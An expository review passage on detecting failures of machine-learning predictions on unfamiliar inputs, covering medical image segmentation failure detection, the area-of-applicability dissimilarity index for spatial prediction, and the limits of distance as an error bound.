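A model may outline a scan from a new hospital well even though the scan is unfamiliar. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested directly how well different methods detect bad outlines. Across five collections of scans, the best method was the average Dice score between the outlines of different ensemble members.

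In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) tested distance scores that do not need access to the segmentation network's hidden layers. One uses the shape of the outline, including its roundness and maximum diameter. Others use features from DINOv3, either for the whole image or mainly for the outlined region. Every score measures Mahalanobis distance to a single centre computed from training scans with correct outlines.

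The table shows excess AURC × 100 for 86 prostate scans from five sites, where lower values are better. The risk is 1 minus the Dice score.

| Distance score | All sites ranked together | Average of separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Outline shape | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| DINOv3, outlined region | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| DINOv3, whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 |

Shape clearly outperforms the regional features when scans from all sites are ranked together, but not when each site's scans are ranked separately. Mean Dice scores ranged from 0.18 at one site to 0.89 at another, so a reliability measure can do well in the combined ranking by distinguishing difficult sites from easy ones. The whole-image features mostly reflected how a site's scans looked and were of little use for judging whether an outline was right.

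Ensemble disagreement scored 3.7 in the separate rankings, and a method that aligns each scan with labelled training scans scored 2.2. With only 12 to 30 scans per site, the differences from the shape and regional scores were not significant. On scans of the hippocampus, a brain region, the ensemble did better than the shape score within sites.

An ensemble can also miss a failure. In *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), disagreement among five networks detected poor outlines with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, but this excluded structures that were not outlined at all. There were 75 such failures for one system and 88 for the other. A distance based on the scan's features does not need an outline, so it could flag some of these failures if the scan itself looks unusual.

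Stored training features can also be used without measuring distance. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) combines one network with statistics of its training features and matches the AUROC of a three-network ensemble for brain tumours. Averaging this method's ranking with the entropy ranking gave the best results among single-network methods.

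### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often map a quantity across a region from measurements at a limited number of places. For example, a model might predict soil carbon from rainfall, temperature and elevation, but the map can include mountains even though all the measurements came from lowlands.

In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), Meyer and Pebesma measure this problem with a dissimilarity index:

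DI = (distance to the nearest training point) / (mean distance among training points)

A location's index is the distance to its nearest training point divided by the mean distance among training points. The input variables are put on a common scale and weighted before the distances are computed. If the nearest training point is 1.2 away and the mean distance is 0.8, the index is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. A value above 1 means that the location is farther from its nearest training point than training points are from one another on average.

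The threshold comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out one part of the training data and tests the model on it. Each training point gets an index based on its nearest neighbour outside its own part. *waywiser* (2023) describes the threshold as the 75th percentile of these values plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.95, so the location with an index of 1.5 lies outside the area of applicability.

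Scientists expect the average cross-validation error to apply inside the area of applicability, but individual predictions there can have much larger errors. A location may also fall inside the area because of a single isolated training point. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance.

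*Area of Applicability for Deep Learning* (Görgen, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the hidden features of networks that classify scenes in Earth-observation images. It tests Euclidean, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, with and without reducing the features to principal components. The conference abstract mentions trade-offs between the distances but gives no figures and no comparison with output confidence.

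### Does greater distance mean greater error?

Suppose the nearest training example has an error of e₀ and lies at distance d from a new input. If the true value changes by at most a for each unit of distance, and the prediction by at most b, then

error ≤ e₀ + (a + b) · d

With e₀ = 0.5, a = b = 2 and d = 1.5, the error can be at most 6.5. It can also be zero, because the true value and the prediction may change together. A larger distance weakens the guarantee from the training data but does not necessarily make the prediction worse.

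For example, a model that has learned y = 2x from values of x between 0 and 1 predicts 20 at x = 10. The error is 0 if the relationship continues and 18 if y levels off at 2, but the distance to the training data is 9 in both cases.

In Joham and colleagues' prostate data, accuracy differed between two test sites with similar, unfamiliar scanning conditions. Both sites used an internal coil at the same magnetic field strength, whereas the training site used an external coil and a stronger field. The mean Dice score was 0.93 at the training site, 0.89 at one test site and 0.63 at the other.

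The bound also fails if inputs with nearly identical features can have very different true values, because no reasonable value of a then exists. Schmid and colleagues found this problem when a molecule moved to the wrong place on a surface. Its nearest neighbours in feature space were likely to stay the same, and distance detected such faulty structures little better than guessing. In Janet and colleagues' test, one manganese complex had an error of 32 kcal/mol, although its distance implied a standard deviation of only 9.4 kcal/mol, near the bottom of the range for the test set.

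Distance can still help to choose new training data, because a lack of similar examples is a reason to collect more. Janet and colleagues added the ten most distant complexes to the training set and retrained the network, which reduced the mean error from 8.6 to 7.1 kcal/mol. Removing those ten from the test set without retraining reduced it to 7.7, so the new data probably improved predictions for the other complexes by about 0.6 kcal/mol. Lysogorskiy and colleagues used their score to steer a simulation of aluminium towards unfamiliar arrangements of atoms. Training on 200 of these instead of 200 from an ordinary simulation reduced the force error on liquid aluminium from 37.9 to 18.4 meV/Å, but made predictions slightly worse for the solid below about 700 K.
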